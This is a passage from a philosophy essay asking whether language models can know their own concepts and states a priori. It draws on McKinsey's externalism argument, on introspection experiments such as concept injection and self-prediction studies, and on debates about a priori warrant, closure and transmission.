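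Like people on Dry Earth, these models have beliefs that fit their apparent evidence but not the world. But they are not duplicates of the models they came from, because fine-tuning changed their weights. The counterpart of Oscar and his double would be a fine-tuned model and an imagined model trained on the same documents in a world where the documents were true. Such a world is easy to imagine for the claim that Indonesia had withdrawn. The two models would have the same weights, so no one could tell from their answers or from probing their internal activity which of them was in that world.

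The examples also involve false beliefs more than empty concepts, since cakes, concrete and gravity exist even if some of what the models learned about them is wrong. A closer parallel would be to train a model on documents about an invented mineral with its own name. If the model treated the mineral as real in tests of this kind, that would support crediting it with an empty concept, for the same reason Segal credits the Fang with one.

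The invented mineral would not by itself be a counterexample to step 2 of the model's argument. The training environment would have included the researchers who made the mineral up, and they had the concept, so one of the alternatives in step 2 would hold. But the model would be wrong to infer from having the concept that the mineral had ever existed.

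## Whether language models have special access to their own states

The first premise of the model's argument is that a model can know a priori that it has the concept *water*. Experiments can test part of this claim, because a model with peculiar access to its own states should be able to report some of them by a means unavailable to anyone else. AI researchers usually call this kind of access "privileged", and most don't address whether it would be a priori.

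Studies of whether language models have special access to their own states have produced conflicting results, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence as mixed. According to a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models can have such access for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably. Some of the disagreement is about what would count as special access.

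### Definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose an undemanding definition on which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes one of the model's internal states and that state helped to cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of how it wrote the poem. Gemini replied, among other things, that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They think the reply imitated how people describe writing and so does not meet their definition.

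A model's "temperature" is a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Gemini cannot look up its temperature, but it can read its own sentences, which a high temperature makes stranger. When it correctly estimates its temperature this way, Comșa and Shanahan do count the estimate as a minimal example of introspection, because the setting affected the text and the text affected the estimate.

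Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a system can accurately report an internal state, and the state can cause the report, without the system introspecting. Suppose someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly report that she has a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but she hasn't introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer. On their definition, introspection must give a system more reliable information about its internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less.

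On the temperature task, four models from OpenAI and Google nearly always judged their temperature to be high after a request for a "crazy" sentence and low after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from a sentence it had written.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2026) sets four conditions for a model's report of its own state to count as introspective. The report must be accurate, and it would have to differ if the state were different. The state must influence the report internally, without the model reading its own output. The model must also register that it is in the state before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate a network so that it tends to produce the word "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It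 might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that word had become likely. The answer would be right, but it would fail the fourth condition because the model would not have recognised anything about itself.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, defend a similar condition. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a network's activity passed a threshold. The rule might be very reliable, but it would not represent the network's state *as* a state.

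McKinsey's argument may not need this last condition. On Byrne's account, people learn what they believe by considering the world, not by inspecting anything inside them. Singh and colleagues mention this view and say their criticism isn't aimed at it. A model that could learn what it believes the way Byrne describes would have a method that works only for its own beliefs, even without a mechanism for monitoring its internal activity.

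### Predicting one's own behaviour

In an early experiment, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared how well two models could predict the behavior of one of them. Their paper, *Looking Inward*, defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that cannot be derived from one's training data. The researchers asked each model about its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount" would be. A model that would answer "Fuji" had to say "u" without first writing out the answer or any reasoning.

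The researchers fine-tuned Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same examples. On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. When they swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6% accuracy. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap.

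In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4o to answer more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it had not simply memorised a description of itself.

The advantage was limited. The models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or how long a response would be. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by internally simulating its answer and then working out the property it was asked about, which would explain why properties of long answers are too hard to predict.

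If so, the model resembles someone who finds out what she would say by imagining being asked. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling, because it concerns what a model would do and not what state it is in. McKinsey's premise is about what state a thinker is in. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider could also learn the answer by running the model on the prompt, so it is debatable whether the experiment shows a way of knowing that others lack.

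Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise the further problem that a model might predict itself better than it predicts other models simply because it is most similar to itself. It would likewise predict a closely related model better than an unrelated one. They therefore looked for an advantage in self-prediction beyond what similarity would explain.

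Researchers tested 21 open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of which was grammatical. They measured each model's knowledge directly by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. They also asked it questions, such as which sentence was better English. If models could introspect on their knowledge of grammar, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model, such as one with the same design and training but different random starting weights. The researchers found no such effect, either here or in a second experiment on predicting words. Both methods usually picked out the grammatical sentence, which showed that the models could understand the questions, but the methods often disagreed about which sentences a given model got wrong.

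This is good evidence that these models had no special access to the probabilities they assign. It is weaker evidence against McKinsey's premise, which concerns what someone is thinking. People cannot introspect on most of what goes on when they produce a sentence, and nobody takes this to show that they don't know what they think. More recently, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduced a benchmark meant to separate self-knowledge from what an outsider could infer. On it, leading models showed privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways, though the ability did not transfer easily between tasks.

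### Planting a concept

Lindsey's experiments test access to a present state more directly, by creating the state. The activity in each layer of a neural network can be written as a vector, a long list of numbers. Lindsey recorded this activity when a Claude model received the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for similar requests about other words. The resulting vector represents *bread*. Adding it to the network's activity during another conversation, which Lindsey calls concept injection, makes the model more likely to talk about bread.

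Lindsey told the models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into them, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one.

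Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of *ocean*, the model denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Lindsey had chosen the vectors and so knew which concept was injected in every trial, while the model usually missed it. A model with peculiar access to its states may therefore still know less about them than an outsider does.

In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the models were reading an unrelated sentence. The models could often name a word they were "thinking about" and still copy out the sentence correctly, so the injection had not just made them misread the text.

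Another experiment asked for introspection less openly. Lindsey inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally replied that it was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept *bread* into the model's activity just before that point, it more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for saying it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting *bread* afterwards, did not have this effect. The model seems to have checked its earlier activity to decide whether the word was its own, and the injection could mislead it into accepting a word it had never chosen.

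In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how open models detect injections. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, they found a group of internal features that normally push the model towards answering "No". An injection activates many earlier features, each sensitive to a different kind of disturbance, and these suppress the "No" features. When the researchers reset the "No" features to their normal level, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

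The ability was absent after pretraining. The pretrained version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, and about as often in trials with one. In a family of models with published intermediate versions, the ability appeared during a later stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone did not produce it. Adding one trained vector to Gemma's activity raised detection by about 75 percentage points for concepts not used to train it, with no false alarms. The low success rates in these experiments may therefore understate what the models can detect.

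### Inference from behaviour

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects that a model estimating its temperature may only be inferring it from its past behaviour. The evidence is public text, which would support the same judgement about another system. The model could therefore be right that some system has a high temperature but wrong that it is that system. Someone who feels a pain, by contrast, can't be wrong about whose pain it is.

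The objection works for temperature, but less well for concept injection. In Lindsey's successful trials, the model reported an injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In one version, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, and it detected injections almost as often. In another, they made the model say the concept word for no apparent reason earlier in the conversation. This gave it something strange to notice in its own output, but neither model ever claimed to detect an injection when there was none.

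A model might also rely on clues in its input. In some earlier studies, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activity. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could predict the labels just as well from the input words alone. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label.

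Concept injection avoids this problem because the input is the same with or without an injection. But Singh and colleagues question what the models are detecting. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified these as injections too. Even when "textual manipulation" was an available answer, the models did not reliably distinguish these prompts from injections, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

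This counts against the claim that the models know someone has tampered with them. But a person can notice a tune running through her head without knowing whether she heard it on the radio or it came to her unprompted. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could truly monitor its states without knowing where they came from, and McKinsey's premise doesn't require that knowledge.

### Bias and training

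An injection might just make a model more likely to answer yes. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original one and got less reassuring results. At one setting, Qwen answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It also answered yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At some settings, though, it reported its own injections more often than it answered yes to any of these questions. A bias toward yes therefore explains part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

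Macar and colleagues give another reason to think so. They tested pairs of the concepts that Gemma detected most easily, pushing the model from the first concept towards the second and then the reverse. For 23.3% of these pairs, Gemma reported an injection in both directions. If injections worked by pushing the model in a single "yes" direction, opposite pushes should never both produce a report.

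A related worry is that an intervention could produce an accurate report by a path that bypasses the state the report describes. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett, who first raised this worry, also offered a reply, which Macar and colleagues cite. A vector for *bread* has no obvious connection to the idea of having been injected, so it is hard to see how the vector could directly cause a report of injection. It also helps that the mechanism seems to respond to more than artificial disturbances. In the experiments in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), the components that detected anomalies were also responsible for reports of signals that arose naturally in the network.

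Developers may also have trained models to describe themselves in certain ways. A model may correctly call itself a neural network because its training data described it as one. Training can also lead models to deny having preferences or experiences. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, asked 115 models what they would choose to write for their own enjoyment, and later had them describe the experience of writing it. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family denied having preferences or experiences in 82–95% of conversations, while most models did so far less often. DeTure regards such denials as trained misrepresentation, but if training can produce denials regardless of the facts, it can also produce affirmations, so neither is strong evidence.

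Training cannot explain the injection results in this way. It may explain why a model can answer the question, but not why it says yes in the right trials, because the researchers chose those trials after training ended. Children also have to learn to say what they are thinking, and this doesn't make their reports untrustworthy. The report needs to depend on the state it describes. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that they could sometimes detect this dependence from a network's internal structure, though they studied preferences acquired in training, not passing states.

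### From noticing a state to knowing its content

As McKinsey's remark about indigestion implies, a model would have to know that its state is a thought about water, not just notice that the state is unusual.

In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the models were much worse at naming an injected concept than at detecting an injection. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in only 13.9% of trials. Of 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. If the model had partial access to the content, one would expect *bread* to produce guesses like "flour" or "toast".

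Even the correct answers may not have come from recognising the concept. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones often came much later. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often at many layers, although its detection rate hardly changed. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects a disturbance, and that the continuing injection then makes it more likely to talk about the concept. Macar and colleagues also found that detecting an injection and naming the concept depend on largely separate mechanisms. Claude Opus 4.1 did better at naming in Lindsey's experiments, but Lindsey was more interested in how models notice an injection, since a model pushed towards a concept would be expected to mention it.

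Lindsey notes that an injected vector may have some meaning for the model other than the one the researcher intended. An externalist would add that looking more closely at the network could not settle what the vector means. Suppose researchers make a vector from the request "Tell me about water" and inject it into the two models with identical weights that were trained on matching texts from Earth and Twin Earth. The vectors and the replies would be the same. If the models named the injected concept correctly every time, the experiment would show that their word matched the word in the researchers' request, but not whether either model was thinking about H2O or XYZ.

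Externalists can still hold that the models know what they are thinking. The word "water" in a model's report gets its content from the same history as the thought it describes. On Earth the report and the thought would both be about water, and on Twin Earth both would be about the other liquid, so each model's report would be true even though neither model could tell the liquids apart. But this works only if the report takes its content from the thought, which it does not do when Qwen answers "apple" after an injection of *bread*.

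## Whether anything a trained network knows about itself is a priori

Having special access to a thought is not the same as knowing a priori that one has it. A model might detect states that nobody else can and still have acquired that ability from its training data. Everything a network can do results from training on data. A quick objection to step 1 of the model's argument is that this training is the model's experience, so the model knows nothing a priori, not even that it has the concept *water*.

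The objection proves too much, because it would also imply that people know nothing a priori. Nobody can do arithmetic without first learning about numbers, usually from teachers and by counting things. As Wright (2023) describes it in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, the standard conception of the a priori excludes reliance on empirical evidence. Someone can still know something a priori if they needed experience to be able to think about the subject.

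### What experience contributes

Philosophers distinguish two roles that experience can play. It has an *enabling* role when it gives someone the concepts she needs to have a thought, and an *evidential* role when it justifies her in believing that the thought is true. Only the evidential role is supposed to make knowledge empirical, or "a posteriori".

Casullo's *Articulating the A Priori–A Posteriori Distinction* quotes Roderick Chisholm's way of distinguishing experience's role in supplying concepts from its role in justifying beliefs. Someone might acquire the concepts *red* and *blue* by looking at particular objects, and then realise that being red excludes being blue. If she later discovers that she misperceived those objects, her conclusion is unaffected. But if she believes that London buses are red because she has seen some, discovering that she misperceived them removes her reason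 for the belief.

A similar test works for training data. If much of what a model read about water were false, it might have many false beliefs about water, but that would be no reason to doubt that it was thinking about water. But if the documents about who trained it were false, it would have no good reason to believe that a certain company had trained it.

The test is harder to apply to dispositions. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on thousands of examples in which the response picks the riskier of two gambles. No text describes the model as risk-seeking, but it later correctly reports that it tends to choose risky gambles. The examples were choices, which are neither true nor false, so they could not have given it false information.

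Experience can undermine the support for almost any belief, but this alone doesn't make the belief empirical. John Hawthorne argued in 2007 that a mathematician's knowledge of a theorem seems to depend on experience, since she would lose it if she got evidence that she was mad. Casullo replies that the same reasoning would make knowledge gained by sight count as knowledge from testimony. Someone who sees a barn would stop knowing that it was there if people told her that a gas in the area caused hallucinations of barns. Her knowledge depends on not having received such a warning, but it isn't based on anyone's testimony. Similarly, a user could give a model reason to doubt its report of its own state by telling it that researchers had tampered with it, even though the report was never based on what users say.

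Whether introspection can be a priori also depends on what "experience" means. Boghossian, in *Williamson on the Distinction between the A Priori and the A Posteriori*, discusses a dilemma about whether the word covers only outer experience, such as seeing, or inner experience as well. If it covers inner experience, and introspection involves inner experience, then neither Oscar nor a model knows its own thoughts a priori. In McKinsey's argument, the word means outer experience.

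### Between enabling and evidence

Timothy Williamson, who raised that dilemma, doubts that the two roles cover every case. In an example that Casullo discusses, someone has learned to judge lengths by eye in inches and, separately, in centimetres, but not to convert between them. She pictures two marks nine inches apart and judges that they would be at least nineteen centimetres apart. She isn't remembering marks she once saw or generalising from them. But experience gave her both the two concepts and a calibrated skill at judging distance, and without that skill she could understand both units and still not know the answer. Williamson's *How Deep is the Distinction between A Priori and A Posteriori Knowledge?* (2013) describes the role of such experience as "more than purely enabling but less than strictly evidential".

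Williamson thinks that calibration also affects judgements that philosophers usually call a priori, such as the judgement that whoever knows something believes it. Two people might both understand "know" and "believe" but differ in their past experience just enough to reach opposite verdicts on a hard case. In *Is the A Priori/A Posteriori Distinction Superficial?* (2024), Williamson compares this influence to inputs that modify a computer's program, after which there may be no outputs that are independent of inputs. This description fits training, which changes a network's weights in response to data. Williamson concludes that the distinction between a priori and a posteriori doesn't mark an important difference. He doesn't conclude that all knowledge is empirical, because a system's outputs can also depend heavily on its built-in structure.

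Casullo answers that the judgement about lengths is a posteriori because its justification depends on experience, though not on evidence from experience. Calling it a posteriori doesn't imply that the person inferred it from data. If Williamson were right about "know" and "believe", the judgement about them would be a posteriori too. Philosophers who think it is a priori will deny that experience did more than supply the concepts. *Experience and reasoning* argues that two replies to Williamson fail, one because it excludes clear cases of a priori knowledge and the other because it counts clear cases of empirical knowledge as a priori.

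The model's claim about gambles resembles the judgement about lengths. The model might arrive at it by making an imagined choice, as Binder and colleagues suggested models do when they predict their own behaviour. Whether the claim is then a posteriori in Casullo's sense depends on what training did. If training only made the model like risk, it is no more part of the claim's justification than a person's upbringing is part of her justification for saying she likes risk. If training also taught the model to match its descriptions of itself to its choices, the claim's justification depends on that training.

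### Where the process begins

Another of Hawthorne's puzzles is even closer to the case of a language model. A student learns some laws of nature from a teacher and later uses one to make a prediction. The process that produced the prediction involved experience if it began with the lesson, but not if it began when the student retrieved the law from memory. Hawthorne sees no deep mistake in choosing the shorter process, and on that choice the prediction is a priori.

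The same choice arises whenever a model answers a question without searching the web or consulting documents in its prompt. If the process begins with the question, the model knows a priori that Paris is the capital of France and that a certain company trained it. This would preserve step 1 of the model's argument but make step 5 false, because the model would already know many things a priori about its training environment, and deducing one more would not be absurd.

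Casullo answers by supposing that the student learned one law from a teacher who was usually wrong but happened to be right this time. The student retrieves this law from memory just as he does the others, but he doesn't know that it is true. So the longer history matters to *whether* he knows, and it would be arbitrary to ignore it when asking *how* he knows. Similarly, if two models both output the true statement that a certain company trained them, but one learned it from accurate documents and the other from somebody's lucky guess, only the first would know it.

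Burge reaches a compatible conclusion about memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what he calls *purely preservative memory*, which keeps a belief and its warrant available for later use, as when someone relies on an earlier step of a calculation. Such memory adds no warrant of its own. Graham (2018) explains in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* that what it preserves is a priori or empirical depending on the original warrant. If a model can no longer trace where it learned its developer's name, its belief about the name is still based on testimony.

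### Three ways to classify training

For a person, these questions concern separate things: what she has seen, how she acquired her concepts, and what she inherited. A network's training partly resembles each of these, and the choice of comparison affects what to say about the three claims.

| Training as | "I am now representing water" | "I tend to choose risky gambles" | "I am a language model trained by a certain company" |
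|---|---|---|---|
| A lifetime of evidence | No direct evidence, since the state came later | Empirical if the model learned it from a record of its choices | Empirical, by testimony |
| Concept acquisition | Can be a priori | Needs some further source, such as an imagined choice | Needs some further source, such as testimony |
| Evolution | No less a priori than human introspection | Like noticing an instinct | Innate, but still learned from the world |

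Treating training as a lifetime of evidence works well for the claim about the company but badly for the claim about water, because no document could have been evidence that the model would be representing water at a certain moment in a later conversation. At most, training could have calibrated the model by teaching it which words go with which internal states. For the claim about gambles, the answer depends on the type of training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the answers itself, so its training involves its own choices. In ordinary fine-tuning, someone else has usually written the examples, which show the model how to choose without presenting those choices as its own past behaviour.

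A defender of privileged access would prefer to compare training with concept acquisition. Boghossian and Peacocke allow for a "training period" in which people acquire a concept from experience, after which they can use it to gain new knowledge without further empirical inquiry. Hawthorne objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that externalists cannot easily say when this period ends, since on their view a person can have the concept *sofa* before anyone has taught her that no armchair is a sofa. The boundary is even less clear in a network, because the same small change to the weights may help the model form a concept of water and record that water boils at 100°C. But enabling someone to have a concept is a different role from justifying a belief, even if both happen in the same period. Chisholm's test still distinguishes the two roles when a single document plays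 both.

A model could not learn who trained it from concepts alone. Suppose people introduced the name "Claude" for whatever model Anthropic trains under that name. Anyone who understood the name might know a priori that if Claude exists, Anthropic trained it, but a model would still need some other way to find out that it was Claude.

The comparison with evolution treats the finished weights as an inheritance and each conversation as a new life, so whatever is in the weights might be called innate. Williamson uses the fear of snakes to explain why innate knowledge need not be a priori. If people have innate knowledge that some snakes are dangerous, it counts as knowledge because of how it evolved, so it is a kind of learning by the species. Most defenders of the a priori would put it closer to empirical knowledge. By contrast, Casullo reports that Hawthorne accepts, on one definition, that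 someone born with a reliable mechanism for forming beliefs about ordinary facts would know those facts a priori. If a model's inherited beliefs about its developer are a priori, step 5 is again false.

Evolution is a more useful comparison for the claim about water. Natural selection presumably shaped human introspection too, and hardly anyone thinks this makes Oscar's knowledge of his own thoughts empirical. So a model's reports of its own states aren't empirical just because training shaped its ability to make them. The parallel holds only if the reports depend on the states they describe, which may not be true of the denials that DeTure studied.

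### Models and their duplicates

Hawthorne also considered a definition on which someone knows a claim a priori only if every possible intrinsic duplicate of hers, after existing for the same length of time, would know it too. The definition is meant to capture the idea that a priori knowledge doesn't depend on the knower's surroundings.

Hawthorne rejects it using a thought experiment about an "a priori gas" that makes false claims seem obvious. A man believes that all bachelors are men. His duplicate believes it too, but lives in an area full of the gas and has avoided inhaling it only by luck. He could easily have found it obvious that all bachelors are women. If this means that the duplicate doesn't know that all bachelors are men, then the original man doesn't know it a priori, and very little else would be known a priori either.

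Human duplicates exist only in thought experiments, but developers copy models all the time. One copy might run in a laboratory where researchers keep altering its internal activity so that it confidently gives wrong answers. By luck, they leave it alone while it works out that 7 plus 5 is 12. If the man's duplicate lacks knowledge, so does this copy. The definition then implies that the original model doesn't know a priori that 7 plus 5 is 12, even though nobody has ever interfered with it.

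Casullo thinks Hawthorne should have applied the condition to warrant rather than to knowledge. One can define a priori warrant as warrant that doesn't depend on the external environment, and let knowledge depend on the environment in other ways. The copy in the laboratory could then have the same warrant for its sum as the original, even if the danger prevents it from knowing the answer.

Duplicates also affect the three claims differently. A copy of a company's model would still be right about who trained it, even if somebody ran it on another continent, because a copy keeps its history. But another company could in principle have arrived at exactly the same weights independently, and its model would be an intrinsic duplicate that was wrong about who trained it. So on Hawthorne's definition, no model knows a priori which company trained it. A taste for risky gambles seems to belong to the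 weights, and any duplicate in the same state would share it. Still, a duplicate whose weights had come about by chance might be right about its taste only by luck.

The claim about water causes trouble for the definition. If externalists are right, the model trained on the matching texts from Twin Earth lacks the concept *water*, so it can't know that it is representing water. Read literally, the definition then makes step 1 of the model's argument false. But a literal reading would also prevent anyone from knowing a priori that water is water, which is a good reason to reject that reading. On a looser reading, the duplicate only has to know the corresponding claim about its own liquid, and the Twin Earth model could do that.

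### Computer proofs and philosophy texts

In Boghossian's version of the argument, the thinker must also know a priori that having the concept requires the world to be a certain way. A language model will normally have encountered this idea in philosophy papers, so one might say it knows externalism only by testimony.

Burge once held that testimony can itself give a priori knowledge. In one of Graham's examples, Sally knows a priori that 65,537 is a prime number and tells Rick. Rick needs only the concepts in the sentence to understand it, without looking to see what Sally is pointing at. On Burge's account, hearing her makes the claim available to him but adds nothing to its justification. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, notes the analogy with memory, which keeps the earlier steps of a deduction available without adding to their justification. Rick can therefore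 know a priori that the number is prime without having seen a proof. But if Steve tells Rachel that housecats are smaller than koalas, her knowledge is empirical because Steve's is.

Burge extended the account to computers in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). On this account, a mathematician could know a theorem a priori by accepting a computer's result, even if the proof was too long for her to follow. The chain would have to lead back to a priori warrant, perhaps in the reasoning of the people who wrote the program.

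By 2011 Burge had given up the claim that testimony can provide a priori knowledge. He had inferred that a listener's warrant doesn't rest on perception because it sometimes survives when the listener misperceives the utterance. He came to think that the warrant survives only because people are entitled to presume that perception is generally reliable, which makes all knowledge from other people's words at least minimally empirical. If taking in tokens is enough like hearing or reading, the same applies to what a model accepts on the authority of its training data.

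Even Burge's earlier view would not help a model much with externalism. If McKinsey is right that externalist claims rest partly on the assumption that things like water exist, philosophers know these claims only empirically, and a model that takes their word for it is in Rachel's position. Philosophers also disagree about externalism.

A model could, however, learn about Twin Earth from Putnam and then judge the case for itself, just as a student who works through a textbook proof ends up relying on her own understanding rather than the author's word. The model might have to write out its reasoning and read it back, but this doesn't put it at a special disadvantage. Williamson points out that mathematicians check long proofs on paper by recognising that each step fits a pattern such as "if A then C; A; so C". They use the same ability when they picture the steps in their heads.

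It is harder to tell whether a model's verdict is its own. If most of the papers in its training data agree with Putnam, it may have absorbed their verdict along with the concepts, which would be an example of what Williamson describes. Researchers could learn something by giving it thought experiments on which nobody has published a verdict. Consistent answers, with reasons that carried over from one case to another, would suggest that it was doing more than repeating the literature, but would not show that its judgement was independent of the literature.

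### If self-knowledge is empirical in people too

Some philosophers respond to McKinsey by arguing that even people don't know their own thoughts a priori. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways of defending this view.

Gilbert Ryle held that people find out what they think by observing their own behaviour. Critics object that this underestimates people's advantage over others in knowing their own thoughts. Ryle's defenders answer that people observe far more of their own behaviour than others do. A model that estimates its temperature setting from its own sentences is doing what Ryle describes, but his account doesn't seem to cover Lindsey's trials in which models detected injected concepts.

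Peter Carruthers's view fits those trials better. Carruthers (2011) argues that people attribute thoughts to themselves by interpreting sensory input, as they do when they attribute thoughts to others, but that the input in their own case includes signals from inside their bodies. A network that responded to signs of disturbance in its own activity could be interpreting input in a similar way. McKinsey's argument could then no longer rely on its first premise, for models or for people.

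Bill Brewer's reason is his suggestion that a person can have the concept of an existing kind only if she can pick out instances of it by perception. Anyone who has the concept *water* would then already know by perception where some water is, and couldn't learn for the first time that water exists by noticing what she was thinking. A model trained only on text would fail this requirement and so lack the concept, which also removes the first premise, though for a different reason. A model with a camera might meet the requirement, but its knowledge that it had the concept would be empirical, like Oscar's.

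Brie Gertler (2004) connects the two premises. If Oscar can't know a priori that his thought requires water, he apparently can't tell a priori whether he has the concept *water* or the concept people have on Dry Earth. So he doesn't know a priori that he is thinking about water. If Gertler is right, any doubt about whether the link from concept to world is a priori also threatens the first premise. But her argument assumes that knowing which concept one has requires being able to distinguish it from others, which many externalists deny.

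Burge is one of them. In what he calls pure *cogito* cases, after Descartes's "I think", having a thought is enough to make it true. For example, anyone who thinks "I am now entertaining the thought that water is wet" is thereby entertaining the thought that water is wet. Burge holds that understanding such a thought also gives the thinker a priori warrant to believe it.

If a model can have thoughts of this kind, they are its best candidates for a priori self-knowledge. They don't depend on a calibrated ability to detect internal states, and they would be true even if everything the model had read was inaccurate. They are also enough for step 1, because a model that is having a thought about water has the concept of water. But the model has to think what the sentence expresses, not just print the sentence. Burge's point also doesn't extend to "I tend to choose risky gambles", or to a report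 about a vector that researchers have injected, because thinking these things doesn't make them true.

Someone who thinks that a model knows its thoughts only through a calibrated ability, and who agrees with Casullo that calibration is part of the justification, will reject step 1. That would remove the puzzle if Brewer is right that Oscar has to know about water before he can know that he is thinking about it, but it wouldn't remove it in every case. Suppose developers trained a model to report its states accurately by giving it thousands of examples of its own internal activity with the correct descriptions. Its knowledge that it was representing water would be empirical, but the experience behind it would be of a network's activity, not of water. It would still be strange if the model could deduce from this knowledge that water, or people with the concept, had existed. It would be less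 strange because whoever correctly labeled a state "water" must have had the concept, so the model would already be relying on people with the concept before it deduced that there had been any.

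## Whether warrant passes from the premises to the conclusion

Davies and Wright are willing to grant that Oscar can know both premises of the water argument a priori, and that the conclusion follows. But they deny that he could learn that water exists by putting the premises together. If they are right, externalists can keep privileged access without accepting that Oscar can discover facts about the world a priori in this way, and a model could not discover facts about its training that way either.

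### Closure and transmission

Their reply depends on distinguishing *closure of warrant* from *transmission of warrant*. According to closure, anyone who has warrant for an argument's premises, and for believing that the conclusion follows from them, also has warrant for the conclusion. Transmission further requires that the person gain a warrant for the conclusion by deducing it, so that she could learn it this way for the first time.

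A circular argument satisfies closure but doesn't transmit warrant. An example is "Water exists and Paris is in France, so water exists." Anyone with warrant for the premise has warrant for the conclusion, because the premise includes it, but nobody could learn from this argument that water exists. Wright (2003), in *Some Reflections on the Acquisition of Warrant by Inference*, calls an argument *cogent* if someone could use it to learn that its conclusion is true. An argument can be valid and have well-supported premises without being cogent.

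Some failures of transmission are harder to spot. In an example from Fred Dretske, you see some striped animals in a pen at the zoo and believe they are zebras. If they are zebras, they aren't mules painted to look like zebras. But a casual look does nothing to rule out painted mules. Dretske concluded in 1970 that closure fails, and that you can know the animals are zebras without knowing that they aren't painted mules. Wright thinks this would commit you to saying something like "I have good reason to believe that these are zebras, but for all I'm entitled to suppose, the zoo has been disguising its mules", which nobody thinking clearly could say. He thinks you do have some warrant for dismissing the painted mules, but you didn't get it by looking at the animals.

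### Davies's two principles

In 1998 Davies proposed two limits on transmission. According to the First Limitation Principle, warrant doesn't pass from a premise to a conclusion if the conclusion has to be true for the warrant to count as one. For example, the animals' appearance warrants the belief that they are zebras only if nobody has disguised them, so it can't also warrant the belief that nobody has.

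Under the original Second Limitation Principle, which Wright (2000) restates in *Replies*, warrant doesn't pass to the conclusion if the conclusion has to be true for the person to be able to believe the premise. This applies directly to Oscar, because externalists say that he couldn't have thoughts about water if water didn't exist. But it also rules out an argument that seems perfectly good: "I believe that water is wet, so someone is capable of believing something." Davies and Wright both concluded from this that the principle needed revising.

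Davies's later versions are about what a person can rationally doubt. This change is reasonable, since an argument isn't circular just because some fact has to hold for the evidence to work. As Wright points out, if the person doesn't need warrant for that fact, nothing obvious stops her from learning it by inference. In Davies's 2003 version of the Second Limitation Principle, the thinker accepts that there is such a thought as the premise for her to think, and that the other premises have warrant. If she can't rationally accept this while doubting the conclusion, the argument gives her no warrant for the conclusion. Suppose Oscar accepts that thoughts about water require water, but doubts that water exists. He should then also doubt that there is any such thought as "I am thinking that water is wet", so he can't treat it as an established premise while leaving open whether water exists.

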